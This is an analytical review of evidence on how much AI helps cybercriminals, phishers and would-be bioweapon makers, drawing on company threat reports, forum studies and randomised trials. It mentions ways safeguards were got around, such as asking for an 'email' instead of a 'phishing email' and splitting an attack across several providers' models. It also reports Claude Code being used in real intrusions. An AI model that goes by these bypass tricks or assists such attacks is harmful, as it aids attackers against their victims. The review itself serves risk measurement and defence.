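The next comparison could be even harder, because Anthropic has used these results to adjust its detectors towards the highest-risk offenders. Running the same detector on saved conversations from both periods would make them easier to compare, as it would for an email security company.

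### What requests show about results

AI companies usually can't see what someone does with an answer after copying it out of a chatbot. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a group of banned ChatGPT accounts whose activity was consistent with Chinese intelligence work. The users wrote phishing emails in Chinese, English and Japanese, and their targets included Taiwan's semiconductor industry and American universities. They also asked for help with malware.

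OpenAI found no evidence that ChatGPT gave the group capabilities "beyond well-documented public techniques". The benefits it identified were fewer language errors, faster coding and quicker fixes when something failed. OpenAI's account does not give the number of emails the group sent or the number of people it deceived.

The finding does not rule out uplift, because OpenAI compared the group's methods with what is publicly known, while uplift depends on what these particular people could have done without ChatGPT. Someone who can't write Japanese gains a new ability if ChatGPT lets them phish in Japanese, even though the technique is already known. Faster work is also uplift if it leads to more attacks.

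AI companies can see more of what happens when an offender uses an agent, because the agent needs the result of each command to choose the next one. In 2025 a state-sponsored group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 companies and government agencies. According to Guru and colleagues, Claude stole login keys and used them to move through a victim's cloud systems, while a person directed the final download of data. Anthropic could therefore tell that some of the break-ins had succeeded.

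This is much stronger evidence of harm than a request for a phishing email, but it does not show what the group would have achieved with its usual tools. Hughes and colleagues also cite a critic who pointed to a high failure rate. Egan and Nie (2026) point out in *Fighting AI Cyberattacks Starts With Knowing They’re Happening* that Anthropic caught the group only because it was using Anthropic's own product.

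An AI company can't observe offenders who use a competitor's model or run an open one on their own computers, and it misses some of those on its own platform. For example, the phishing group on OpenAI's platform had looked into automating mass phishing with the Chinese model DeepSeek, but OpenAI could not confirm whether the group did so.

### Whether AI helps beginners

The two kinds of evidence seem to conflict on low-skilled offenders. Hughes and colleagues found that beginners on forums gained little from AI. But Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) concludes that AI can now carry out the later stages of an attack, which used to require technical knowledge, for less sophisticated offenders.

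The difference in dates explains very little of the disagreement. Anthropic's data run from March 2025 to March 2026, and the forum data cover that whole period plus about four more months.

Differences between the populations probably explain more. A beginner who gives up after a few bad answers may complain on a forum but is unlikely to be among Anthropic's 832 accounts, which had to contain enough malicious activity to analyse in detail. "Unsophisticated" can also mean different things. OpenAI used the word for the phishing group but also called the group technically competent, which few people would say of a forum beginner.

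Anthropic's measure of skill is also uncertain, because Claude graded it from each offender's prompts and use of tools. An expert who gives an agent short instructions might look like a novice. The correlation between skill and the rest of the risk score was only 0.28, so differences in skill accounted for about 8% of the variation in risk (0.28² ≈ 0.08). Guru and colleagues take this as a sign that skill is a poor guide to how much offenders gain from AI. But grading errors would also weaken the correlation, even if skill mattered a great deal.

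Finally, the sources record different outcomes. If a beginner asks Claude to break into a second computer and fails, Anthropic can still count the attempted technique. The same person might then write on a forum that AI is useless for hacking, and both records would be accurate.

Some low-skilled offenders are probably attempting parts of an attack that they would not have tried alone, but neither source shows that many succeed. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial, also found only limited evidence of greater uplift for novices. This evidence cannot easily rule out success by a few beginners, because they would have little reason to post about it.

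### How long the evidence will last

Both sources may become less informative. The essay *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* suggests that offenders may move from public forums to private channels. Hughes and colleagues already see several forums losing visitors and struggling with low-quality posts that members generate with chatbots to improve their reputations. As these posts multiply, researchers will find it harder to tell what offenders actually think.

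AI companies have the most detailed records, but these cover offenders only while they use the companies' products. The essay gives three reasons why offenders might leave: open models could become good enough for the price, safeguards on closed models could become too strict, or most attacks might not need the best models. Offenders can also divide an attack among several companies' models, so that each company sees only an innocent-looking part.

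If a company blocks more malicious requests and offenders switch to an open model, the company's records will show less misuse even if the number of attacks stays the same. Offenders have some incentive to switch. Egan and Nie cite US government tests in which a DeepSeek model was 12 times more likely than leading American models to follow malicious instructions.

Evidence from victims' computers does not depend on which model the attacker used, so it should still be available if attackers move to open models. But few victims pay for an investigation thorough enough to find signs of AI, and AI may get better at hiding them. In rare cases, investigators get access to the attacker's own server, where the evidence can be as detailed as an AI company's records. In one such case, the security company Gambit Security recovered the attacker's instructions and project files for Claude Code.

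The essay also recommends honeypots, which are decoy computers that attract attackers so that researchers can study them. A honeypot could record attacks by agents running any model, including those that would have failed against a real target. Researchers could keep the decoys unchanged for years, which would remove one cause of misleading trends. But honeypots mainly attract attackers who search the internet for any weak computer, so they would miss a gang that chooses its victims carefully.

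### Linking company records with incidents

Linking AI companies' records of what offenders asked for to victims' accounts of what happened to them would show which requests led to attacks. OpenAI's phishing case included a partial link, because someone had registered a ChatGPT account with an email address that had reportedly also sent phishing messages. Some of the code the group worked on also resembled malware that security companies had already described.

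Aguirre and colleagues, whose trial was run by the research organisation RAND for AISI, recommend that AI companies and security analysts build a widely accessible database of correlations between AI misuse and malicious cyber activity. Wide access would let outsiders check the companies' claims. It could also show offenders what gets them caught, so the public version would probably have to omit the details that make individual matches convincing.

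The Paris Peace Forum's *Bridging the Evidence Gap on AI Misuse in Cyberspace* (July 2026) explains why it is difficult to link different companies' records. AI companies see prompts, network security companies see traffic, and endpoint security companies see what runs on a victim's computer. They keep records in different formats and under different legal rules, and they have no agreed standard for flagging an incident as AI-related. The Forum warns that even combined records may not show whether AI made a phishing campaign more effective.

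The Paris Peace Forum, a non-profit based in France, is organising a coalition to produce a yearly AI-Cyber Threat Index. It plans to combine analyses that members already publish or choose to share with data such as the prices of criminal AI tools and incident records from hospitals and charities. The Forum scheduled the first index for 10–11 November 2026 but does not appear to have published it yet.

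A shared vocabulary would make different organisations' figures easier to compare. But the plan does not require members to hand over raw records, so the index could not match individual accounts with attacks. It could also repeat its sources' faults. In its own paper, the Forum states that AI-enabled operations rose by about 89% in 2025 and attributes the figure to "consolidated industry telemetry", but it comes from CrowdStrike alone and covers groups that CrowdStrike labelled "AI-enabled".

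Other proposals would give governments a larger role. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* calls for a public exchange that would combine signals from AI companies, cloud providers and others. Egan and Nie propose a US review board with the legal power to demand evidence about serious incidents. An earlier board for cyber incidents lacked that power, and the Trump administration dissolved it in 2025. A board that investigated a few major attacks could establish AI's role in each case much more reliably than a survey or a company's press release, though it could not estimate how common AI misuse is.

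Linking AI companies' records with security companies' records would also make it possible to compare a group's attacks before and after a ban. An AI company knows exactly when it banned a group, and security companies may know how many attacks the group made before and afterwards. If attacks by banned groups fell by 30% in the following month, while attacks by similar groups that kept their access stayed level, that would be evidence that the banned groups had depended on AI, at least in the short term.

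The result could understate or overstate how much AI helped the groups. A banned group might switch to another model within a day, so a small fall in attacks would not show that AI was unimportant. Companies may also tend to catch groups during unusually active periods, after which attacks would probably have fallen anyway. Choosing comparison groups that had been equally active before the ban would reduce this second problem, but companies would have to identify offenders and leave them on the platform, which they could hardly justify. Researchers would have to rely on groups that the companies discovered later, after those groups had already done harm.

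## Randomised trials of AI help in cyber attacks and phishing

Forum posts and AI companies' records provide conflicting evidence on whether AI helps beginners to hack, partly because they cover different people. An uplift trial can test this directly. Researchers give AI to some volunteers at random, set everyone the same tasks and compare the results. This measures uplift on those tasks much more reliably than comparing trends does, but using the result to estimate uplift in real attacks requires further assumptions.

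### How an uplift trial works

Researchers first decide whose uplift they want to measure. If they are worried about beginners, they might recruit students with no hacking experience and pay them to take part. They then choose at random who gets AI. They can do this separately within each skill level, so that most of the experts don't end up in one group by chance.

The control group does the same tasks without AI, so the measured benefit of AI depends on what other help that group has. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, interviewed 16 practitioners with experience of such studies. Some studies limit the control group to web search, while others let it consult human experts. A chatbot that looks very useful compared with web search might add little for someone who can ask an expert.

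Hacking trials often use capture-the-flag challenges, in which participants break into a practice computer and find a hidden piece of text that proves they succeeded. Researchers record who finishes, how long they take and how far the others get.

Researchers then compare the two groups' averages. The safest analysis counts everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to, even people who had access to AI but never used it. If researchers dropped those people, the AI group might end up more motivated than the control group.

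Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may already be better hackers, just as more skilled gangs may adopt it first. Randomising balances skill between the groups on average, so the difference in their results is uplift plus some chance variation, which the confidence interval takes into account.

Trend comparisons are between years, which differ in many ways besides how good AI is. In a randomised trial, the groups with and without AI help work during the same period, so outside events affect them equally. Researchers also observe every attempt, so the results don't depend on what share of crimes is recorded.

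### RAND's trial for AISI

AISI commissioned RAND to test how much AI helps people below expert level. Between September 2025 and January 2026, Aguirre and colleagues gave hacking challenges to 157 participants, half with AI and half without. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. RAND analysed novices separately from technical participants, some of whom had a background in cybersecurity.

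The challenges formed three attack chains, each a series of tasks that make up a complete attack. They covered network operations, breaking into an operating system, and finding and exploiting software flaws. Participants had eight hours.

AI raised the share of participants who completed the easiest chain by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. The uplift estimates were generally not statistically significant across skill tiers and chains.

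AI may still have had an effect. Suppose a hypothetical trial has 40 novices in each group, and 38% finish with AI compared with 20% without. The uplift is 18 points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −2 to +38. Comparing uplift between skill levels is even harder, because the comparison combines the uncertainty of four groups. If 55% of technical participants finished with AI and 50% without, again with 40 in each group, their uplift would be 5 points. That is 13 points less than the novices' uplift, but the interval for the difference would run from about −16 to +42. RAND is therefore right to describe its evidence of higher uplift among novices as limited.

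The harder chains are even less informative. If nearly everyone in both groups fails, the measured uplift is close to zero, even if AI got people much further than they would have got alone. Results for the separate steps can capture some of this progress. RAND found that AI helped novices most with the first questions in a chain, which it calls "onboarding" uplift. RAND thinks AI gave them some mix of basic skills and motivation to carry on. Outside a trial, this could matter for people who would otherwise give up in the first hour.

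Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants 1.4 times faster, but these differences were not statistically significant either. This comparison leaves out everyone who failed, so randomisation does not fully protect it from bias. If AI enabled some slower people to finish, they would lower the average speed of the AI group, and the comparison would understate the true gain.

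The models' safeguards also hindered participants. Half of the participants with AI had a request refused, and 40% of that half (about a fifth of the AI group) needed three or more follow-ups. The trial therefore measured the uplift from models that sometimes refuse, and an equally capable model without safeguards might have helped more.

### Rerunning the challenges with an agent

Four weeks after publishing the trial, RAND published a retest, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave the same challenges to Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Claude Code solved each challenge in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20. The researchers put no meaningful hacking knowledge in their prompts and stepped in only to deal with stuck processes.

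The retest had no new participants and no control group, so it was not a second trial. The researchers operated the agent themselves, so the retest measures what the agent can do, not what novices would achieve with it. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone able to install Claude Code could now solve the challenges in under an hour. That is plausible, since simple prompts were enough. But a novice might fail to install it, stop it too early or ask for the wrong thing, and beginners on hacking forums were still complaining in 2026 that they couldn't get useful results from AI.

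The retest also used newer models and had them work as agents that ran commands themselves, whereas participants in the trial had used chatbots. The results don't show how much each change contributed.

In one case, a model used progress that another model had left on the target, which saved time and money. The time and cost of that run are therefore too low to represent an attack on a fresh target. Sperisen and colleagues warn that agents could also exploit real systems only partly repaired after an earlier attack, and that this would make it harder to work out who did what.

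Despite these weaknesses, the retest shows how quickly a trial can become outdated. Almost no one in the trial had completed the harder chains. If novices can get the agent to do what it did for the researchers, uplift on those chains went from roughly zero to nearly 100 points in less than a year. The trial may have been accurate about chatbots from 2025, but it was a poor guide to the tools available when it came out in May 2026. Similarly, in biology, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans found in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that models from mid-2025 had often given trial participants wrong advice on points that 2026 models get right.

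Models have improved further since the retest. AISI reports that a later version of Claude Mythos Preview completed both of the simulated networks AISI was using at the time. The two models that broke into Zero Energy are newer than that version.

### A trial of people working with an agent

In *Beyond Automation* (November 2026), Yu, Zhang and colleagues recruited 40 people to do penetration testing, which means breaking into a system with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses. They matched participants into 20 pairs, mainly by experience, and randomly gave one person in each pair an AI agent, Claude Code running the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Everyone had eight hours to attack an identical practice network. Participants earned between 1 and 8 points for each weakness they proved, depending on how serious it was.

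| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 65.95 | 26.75 |
| Median score | 56.5 | 13 |
| Mean number of weaknesses found | 15.3 | 5.6 |
| Participants who got into the internal network | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Participants who attacked targets they had no permission for | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

The effect was large enough to detect even in a small trial. The person with AI scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs. If AI made no difference, each pair would be a coin toss, and a result at least this lopsided would happen about 4 times in 10,000. The share of participants who got into the internal network was 50 percentage points higher with AI, with a rough 95% confidence interval of 24 to 76.

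Several differences could explain why this uplift was much clearer than in RAND's trial. Participants had an agent instead of a chatbot, and they received credit for partial success. The researchers also chose a setup in which refusals seldom interrupted the work, as offenders could too.

Yu and colleagues also let the agent attack the network without a person. It scored 76, more than the average participant with AI, but never got into the internal network. This was a single run, so luck may have affected the result. Still, a test of AI alone could have missed much of what people achieved with it. A participant without AI got the highest score of all, 158, so AI was not essential to a good result.

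Participants with AI made 505 attempts against forbidden targets, compared with 8 in the control group, although four people made 87% of them. Criminals would not be bound by such limits, but careless scanning is likely to set off alarms. A security team might have caught some of these participants, which would have reduced the uplift.

### Phishing emails

In phishing experiments, researchers can randomise the victims instead of the attackers. For *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues recruited 101 people, mainly through flyers and mailing lists at universities. Participants expected "targeted marketing emails" and did not know the study was about phishing. The researchers randomly assigned each person to receive one of four kinds of email.

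| Email | Tailored to | Clicked the link |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted from real spam (control) | University researchers in general | 12% |
| Written by human experts | Students and researchers at universities | 54% |
| Written by AI | The individual | 54% |
| Written by AI and checked by people | The individual | 56% |

The AI tool used GPT-4o to search the web for information about each person and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write the email. 88% of its profiles were accurate and sufficiently detailed. Participants had already told the researchers their university and field, which made the right person easier to find. Most models refused to write a "phishing email", but asking for an "email" usually got around this.

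The uplift depends on what an offender would have sent without AI. It could be about 42 points for someone who would have sent ordinary spam, but close to zero for an expert. The experiment compared emails, though, and no beginners took part as attackers. The researchers designed the tool and its long prompt themselves, and estimate that building such a system takes about 260 hours. A beginner's uplift would therefore also depend on being able to build or buy the tool.

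The AI emails did better than spam, but the sample of about 25 people per group was too small to show that they were as good as the experts' emails. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between AI and experts runs from roughly −28 to +27 points.

A formatting mistake makes the tie even less certain. In 11 of the 24 expert emails, the link covered a large block of text instead of a few words. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked, compared with 5 of the other 13 (38%). The difference may be due to chance, but without the mistake the AI might have beaten the experts.

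The gain in speed was much clearer. The researchers took about 34 minutes per person to collect information and write an email by hand, but an average of 2 minutes 41 seconds to check and improve the AI's work, or 92% less. Comparing click rates would not measure this throughput uplift.

Heiding and colleagues also estimated what this speed is worth to a criminal. The expected income from one email is

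payment per victim × click rate × share of clicks that lead to a payment

With the researchers' middle estimates, the expected income per email is $136 × 0.54 × 0.0235, or about $1.73, whether an expert or AI writes it. An expert who takes 30 minutes per email earns about $3.50 an hour before costs, while an automated system that sends one a minute earns just over $100. The estimate is uncertain because the researchers had no credible figure for the share of phishing clicks that lead to a payment and used one from ordinary marketing instead. They also left out the time it takes to turn a click into money, and including it would reduce the hourly income.

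The click rates also cover only emails that got through spam filters, because the researchers edited or dropped control emails that were blocked. Filters blocked none of the AI emails, so AI's advantage over ordinary spam could be larger than 42 points. The models date from 2024, although the journal version came out in February 2026.

### A competition without random assignment

Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* says a 2025 competition may have produced the largest controlled dataset of its kind. The company Hack The Box held the three-day event, NeuroGrid, on its hacking platform. The competition was controlled in that every team faced the same 36 challenges, but nobody randomly assigned teams to use AI.

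Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* compares 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 human-only teams. The AI teams' solve rate was 3.2 times as high, but teams chose for themselves whether to use AI, and this self-selection could account for much of the difference. Suppose AI had no effect, strong teams solved 40% of the challenges and weak teams solved 5%. If half of the AI teams were strong but only a tenth of the human-only teams were, the AI teams would solve 22.5% on average and the human-only teams 8.5%, a ratio of 2.6.

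Comparing strong teams with each other removes some of this difference. Mitchell (2026), in *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies*, reports that the advantage fell to 1.7 times among the top 5% of teams. The weaker AI teams were 12.5% slower than similar human-only teams, which Hack The Box attributes to limited oversight and inexperience with the tools. But the teams were grouped by their competition results, which AI may have affected, so skill measured beforehand would be a better basis for comparison.

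The analysis also leaves out teams that registered but never attempted a challenge. This removed similar shares of the human-only teams (28%) and the AI teams (23%), so it probably did not distort the comparison much.

A human-only team came first, solving all 36 challenges, while the best AI team solved 32. This is weak evidence that the best humans outperform AI, because there were eight times as many human-only teams, which made it more likely that one of them would be exceptional.

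At a later Hack The Box competition, 17 of the top 25 teams used agents. *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026) concludes that the people who least needed help were the ones using AI. That may be true, but the final ranking cannot show it, because AI may have put those teams near the top. Their rankings from before they adopted AI would be better evidence. Hack The Box could also make its next competition a randomised trial by randomly assigning AI to teams willing to play with or without it.

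### Volunteers and practice targets

Researchers studying criminals have to use students, security professionals and other volunteers as stand-ins. Offenders may persist longer than someone paid for a day's work, or they may give up sooner because nobody is paying them to stay. Results from volunteers could therefore be too high or too low. Practitioners interviewed by Paskov and colleagues said that researchers should choose incentives and tasks that make volunteers behave more like offenders.

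Volunteers also differ in how well they use AI. One practitioner expected complete beginners to gain little at first, but thought they might succeed after six months of learning about AI. Researchers can measure skill with AI in advance, balance it between the groups or train everyone. A trial with trained participants estimates what AI could do for people who know how to use it, which may be more relevant to decisions about the next few years than to those about current risk.

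Practice targets, like AISI's simulated networks, rarely have active defenders. Another practitioner, working on a cybersecurity study, asked, "if it's not realistic, then who cares about the uplift that's given?" Sperisen and colleagues recommend adding active defenders, but acknowledge that this would cost much more and that the results would depend on the defenders' skill. Since defenders can use AI too, a trial could randomise access to it on both sides to test whether AI still gives attackers an advantage when defenders also have it.

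Any trial also covers only a few attack methods. AI that doesn't help people exploit one kind of software flaw may still help them steal passwords. The practitioners suggested that organisations build a shared library of tasks, which would cover more methods and spread the cost. They also suggested asking experts before a trial how realistic its tasks are and what the possible results would mean, so that nobody can reinterpret the tasks to suit the outcome.

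### When the control group uses AI

People in a drug trial can rarely get the drug by themselves, but a control group with internet access can open a chatbot in seconds. This makes AI look less useful than it is. If AI helps everyone who uses it equally, then

measured uplift = true uplift × (share of the AI group using AI − share of the control group using AI)

Suppose the true uplift is 20 points, everyone in the AI group uses AI, and 30% of the control group also uses it against the rules. The measured uplift will be 20 × (1 − 0.3) = 14 points. Researchers can recover the true figure by dividing 14 by 0.7, but only if they know what share of the control group used AI.

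The practitioners' remedies include locked-down laptops, blocked websites and an amnesty after the trial for participants who admit to using AI. Some also suggested excluding people who broke the rules, but that can undo the randomisation, because the cheats may have been the most determined members of the control group. It is safer to report the result for everyone, and then the figure corrected for cheating. Prizes can imitate the rewards of crime, but they also make cheating more tempting.

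A control group without AI is also becoming less realistic, because many offenders already have access to it. A trial that compared a new model against web search alone would mostly measure uplift that older models already provide.

The AI can also change during a trial. One practitioner noticed that the same model refused many more requests after an update. If a trial lasts for months, early and late participants may in effect use different products. Developers could prevent this by giving researchers access to a fixed version. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) also recommends fixing the version.

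Participants always know whether they have AI, and those who do may try harder because they expect to succeed. This effect is only partly an error, because offenders also know when they have AI and may be bolder as a result. Researchers can at least avoid telling the people who grade the results which group each participant was in.

### Reporting standards

Published results often omit basic facts, such as whether participants had a day or a week for the task. Of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed, three were unlikely to be published because of security or commercial concerns. The practitioners suggested giving sensitive details only to approved readers, so that someone outside the research team could still check the work.

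Kelly and colleagues propose 33 guidelines for such trials. These cover whether the tasks measure the intended skill, whether AI caused the difference, which people and settings the result applies to, whether the statistics are strong enough, and whether others can check the work. The proposal has four levels of openness. Researchers first disclose which good practices they followed, then share their materials, then have an independent party verify them. At the highest level, others repeat the analysis or the whole study.

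Kelly and colleagues would require a p-value below 0.005, instead of the usual 0.05, for new claims that AI has an effect. This would reduce false alarms but require larger trials. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the completion rate from 20% to 38%, a trial needs about 96 people per group at the usual threshold and about 163 at the stricter one.

The stricter threshold could be harmful if a company treated every result that missed it as proof of safety. A trial with an estimated uplift of 18 points and a p-value of 0.03 would miss the threshold but still be a reason for concern. Kelly and colleagues also ask researchers to report the effect size with its confidence interval, which is more useful for safety decisions because it shows how large the uplift could plausibly be.

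Larger and better-checked trials also take longer, and RAND's was out of date within months. One compromise would be to keep the challenges private, run every major new model on them without participants, and hold a new trial when the results change sharply. The runs without participants would be cheap, as RAND's retest was, and a new trial would show whether people can use the improvement.

### How many people will try

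A trial measures how people perform when researchers ask them to attempt an attack, not how many people would attempt one in real life. Suppose 1,000 offenders each try once, and AI raises their success rate from 10% to 15%. Successful attacks rise from 100 to 150. If easy tools also attract 4,000 newcomers who each try once, and 5% of them succeed, there are another 200 successful attacks. A trial with the original offenders could detect the 50 extra attacks but not the 200 by newcomers.

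Trials can also overstate real-world uplift. A trial might find large uplift among people who would never commit a crime, or on a type of attack that earns too little to interest criminals.

One practitioner suggested studying staged releases, where people decide for themselves whether to use a new AI product and for what. But researchers would then have to count crimes instead of watching volunteers, so the recording rate would again be a problem.

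## Trials in biology, where there are almost no incidents to count

Fraud and hacking are common enough to count, even if the counts are unreliable. Biological attacks that kill many people are so rare that incident statistics cannot show whether AI has made them more likely. The best evidence comes from trials in which volunteers do harmless laboratory work, answer written questions or draw up plans.

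### What a few quiet years can show

If attacks happen independently at an average rate of λ a year, the probability of seeing none in n years is

P(no attacks) = e^(−λn)

This probability falls to 5% when λn is about 3, because e^(−3) ≈ 0.05. So after n years without an attack, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n a year, at 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

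There has been no known mass-casualty biological attack in the four years since ChatGPT's release. By the rule of three, the underlying rate could still be as high as three attacks every four years. Lowering that limit to one attack a century would take 300 years without an attack.

Four years without an attack are also weak evidence that AI has not increased the risk. Suppose the rate before chatbots was one attack a century, and AI multiplied it by ten. The chance of no attack in four years would still be 67%, compared with 96% if AI had made no difference. Someone who initially thought the two possibilities equally likely should now be only 59% confident that AI made no difference.

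A single attack would be more surprising, but the rate would remain almost as uncertain. After one attack in four years, the 95% confidence interval would run from about one attack every 160 years to 1.4 attacks a year. Investigators would also have to establish whether the attacker could have succeeded without AI.

Counting lesser crimes, such as attempts to make poisons at home, would give larger numbers. But these crimes require different skills, so a rise in them might not mean a catastrophe has become more likely.

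### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a non-profit that studies AI in biology, directly tested AI's effect on laboratory work in an eight-week trial from June to August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial. It had 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. Earlier published studies of hands-on laboratory work had involved ten people or fewer.

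The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group had the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology requests. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before learning which group they were in.

Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They had a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

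The five tasks resembled stages in making a virus from its genetic sequence but used harmless materials. Three of them formed the core workflow, and completing all three was the main outcome.

| Task | Internet only (76 people) | With AI (77 people) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes | 59 (78%) | 63 (82%) | 0.329 |
| Growing cells (core) | 42 (55%) | 53 (69%) | 0.059 |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 14 (18%) | 12 (16%) | 0.752 |
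| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 9 (12%) | 14 (18%) | 0.192 |
| Measuring RNA | 5 (7%) | 8 (10%) | 0.290 |
| All three core tasks | 5 (6.6%) | 4 (5.2%) | 0.759 |

Slightly fewer people completed the core workflow with AI than without it, and the difference was far from statistically significant (p = 0.759). This p-value is not the probability that AI has no effect.

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where the AI group also succeeded about six days sooner on average (p = 0.02). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of the AI group and 63% of the internet group grew cells (p = 0.025). These extra results are suggestive, but the researchers made many comparisons and did not adjust for the greater chance of a false positive.

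### What the trial could have detected

A trial's power is its chance of finding a statistically significant effect if a real effect of a given size exists. When planning their trial, Hong and colleagues assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core workflow. With about 75 people in each group, the trial would have had 90% power to detect that difference.

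The tasks were much harder than the researchers expected, which greatly reduced the trial's statistical power. With five successes in the internet group, the AI group would have needed at least 13, or 2.6 times as many, for a significant result. If AI doubled the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would detect the effect only about 29% of the time. Hong and colleagues give a similar figure, 36%, for a doubling of the odds. Detecting a doubled success rate 80% of the time would require at least 250 people in each group.

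The null result therefore doesn't rule out a large relative uplift. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have more than doubled the success rate or cut it by about three quarters.

The trial does rule out some larger claims. The interval for the difference runs from 9.9 percentage points worse with AI to 6.9 points better, which excludes the 21.6-point gain in the original plan. The AI group's success rate has a 95% interval of about 2% to 13%, so most novices using these models this way for eight weeks would almost certainly have failed to complete the workflow.

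The result surprised many experts. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 30 superforecasters, who have strong records in forecasting competitions, and 47 specialists in biosecurity or virology to predict the result. According to Hong and colleagues, the predicted success rates were 12% with the internet and 27% with AI. A co-author of the trial, writing for METR (2026), reports that several people somewhat lowered their estimates of the current risk after seeing the result.

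Some reduction was reasonable, because the AI group did far worse than the predicted 27%. But the internet group also did worse than predicted, so part of the surprise was that the work was harder than expected. The forecasts implied that AI would multiply success by 2.25, which is still within the trial's confidence interval.

### Progress through the steps

Only nine people completed the core workflow, so the main outcome reflects little of what happened in the laboratory. Hong and colleagues therefore divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and found that the AI group had a higher completion rate on all of them except the final step of assembling DNA.

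Results on the 21 steps are not independent evidence, because anyone who reaches a late step must have completed the earlier ones. A group in which more people complete the early steps will tend to stay ahead on later ones even if AI gives no further help.

An ordinal model takes this into account by using a single result per person for each task, the furthest step they reached. For each task, the model has the form

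log odds of reaching step k or beyond = αₖ + β × AI

The variable AI is 1 for people in the AI group and 0 for the rest. The number αₖ reflects how hard step k is to reach, and β is the effect of AI. If e^β were 1.5, for example, AI would multiply the odds of reaching each step by 1.5. If 30% of people reached a step without AI, about 39% would reach it with AI, and a 6.6% completion rate would rise to about 9.6%.

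The probability that AI had a positive effect ranged from 81% to 96% across the four tasks. This is better evidence of some benefit than the main outcome, because the statistical model includes partial progress as well as complete success. But these probabilities don't measure the size of the effect, which could be small.

The model also assumes that AI multiplies the odds by the same amount at every step. That may be wrong, since the AI group was ahead in the early stages of assembling DNA but not at the end. If AI mainly helps people get started, as RAND found in its hacking trial, the model will overestimate how much AI helps them finish.

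In another analysis after the trial, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). They conclude that the average uplift was probably modest, which is fair for these tasks and models.

### Novices on written tests

Novices gained much more from AI on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology tests. Some problems took an hour or two, and participants had up to 13 hours for the longest. As in the Active Site trial, they had either the internet alone or the internet plus leading models from mid-2025.

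Zhang and colleagues found that novices' accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17% with AI, a large, roughly 3.5-fold increase. They report that novices were 4.16 times as accurate with AI (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is a ratio of odds, not of accuracy.

Novices with AI outscored experts using only the internet on three of the four tests that had expert scores. On a test of solving practical problems in virology, novices scored 5% without AI and 28% with it, while experts scored 22%. On a test about human pathogens, novices scored 10% without AI and 41% with it, while experts scored 31%. Experts did better on the molecular biology test, scoring 33% compared with 25% for novices with AI.

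The comparison with experts is not quite fair, because experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and novices had up to an hour and a half. The comparison between novices with and without AI is sounder, but it depends on ten participants from non-scientific backgrounds, who answered all the written questions, alternating between having AI and not having it. The other 47, who had scientific or technical training, mostly did one long coding task each. A different ten might have gained noticeably more or less from AI.

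AI showed no benefit on one long task, a virus design problem for which everyone had received the key scientific paper. Novices scored 58% without AI and 53% with it. Much of AI's help may therefore come from finding the right source, although this problem's instructions and grading were also flawed.

Zhang and colleagues also argue that safeguards barely hindered participants, because 89.6% of those with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past them. This is weak evidence, because it comes from an AI system's reading of what participants chose to write. The same method detected AI refusals for 22% of participants working without AI, close to the 25% rate among those working with it.

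### Why written tests and bench work diverge

On a written test, AI can supply the answer. In many of the tests, AI alone scored higher than novices using AI, so some participants would have done better by copying its answer. In a laboratory, however, someone still has to carry out the steps, notice when something has gone wrong and decide what to try next.

Part of this is hands-on skill, or "tacit knowledge", which people learn by doing or watching. Both groups at Active Site named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) describes a related weakness of existing tests, which often use charts and images chosen for scientific papers, whereas everyday laboratory work involves failed experiments and conflicting observations.

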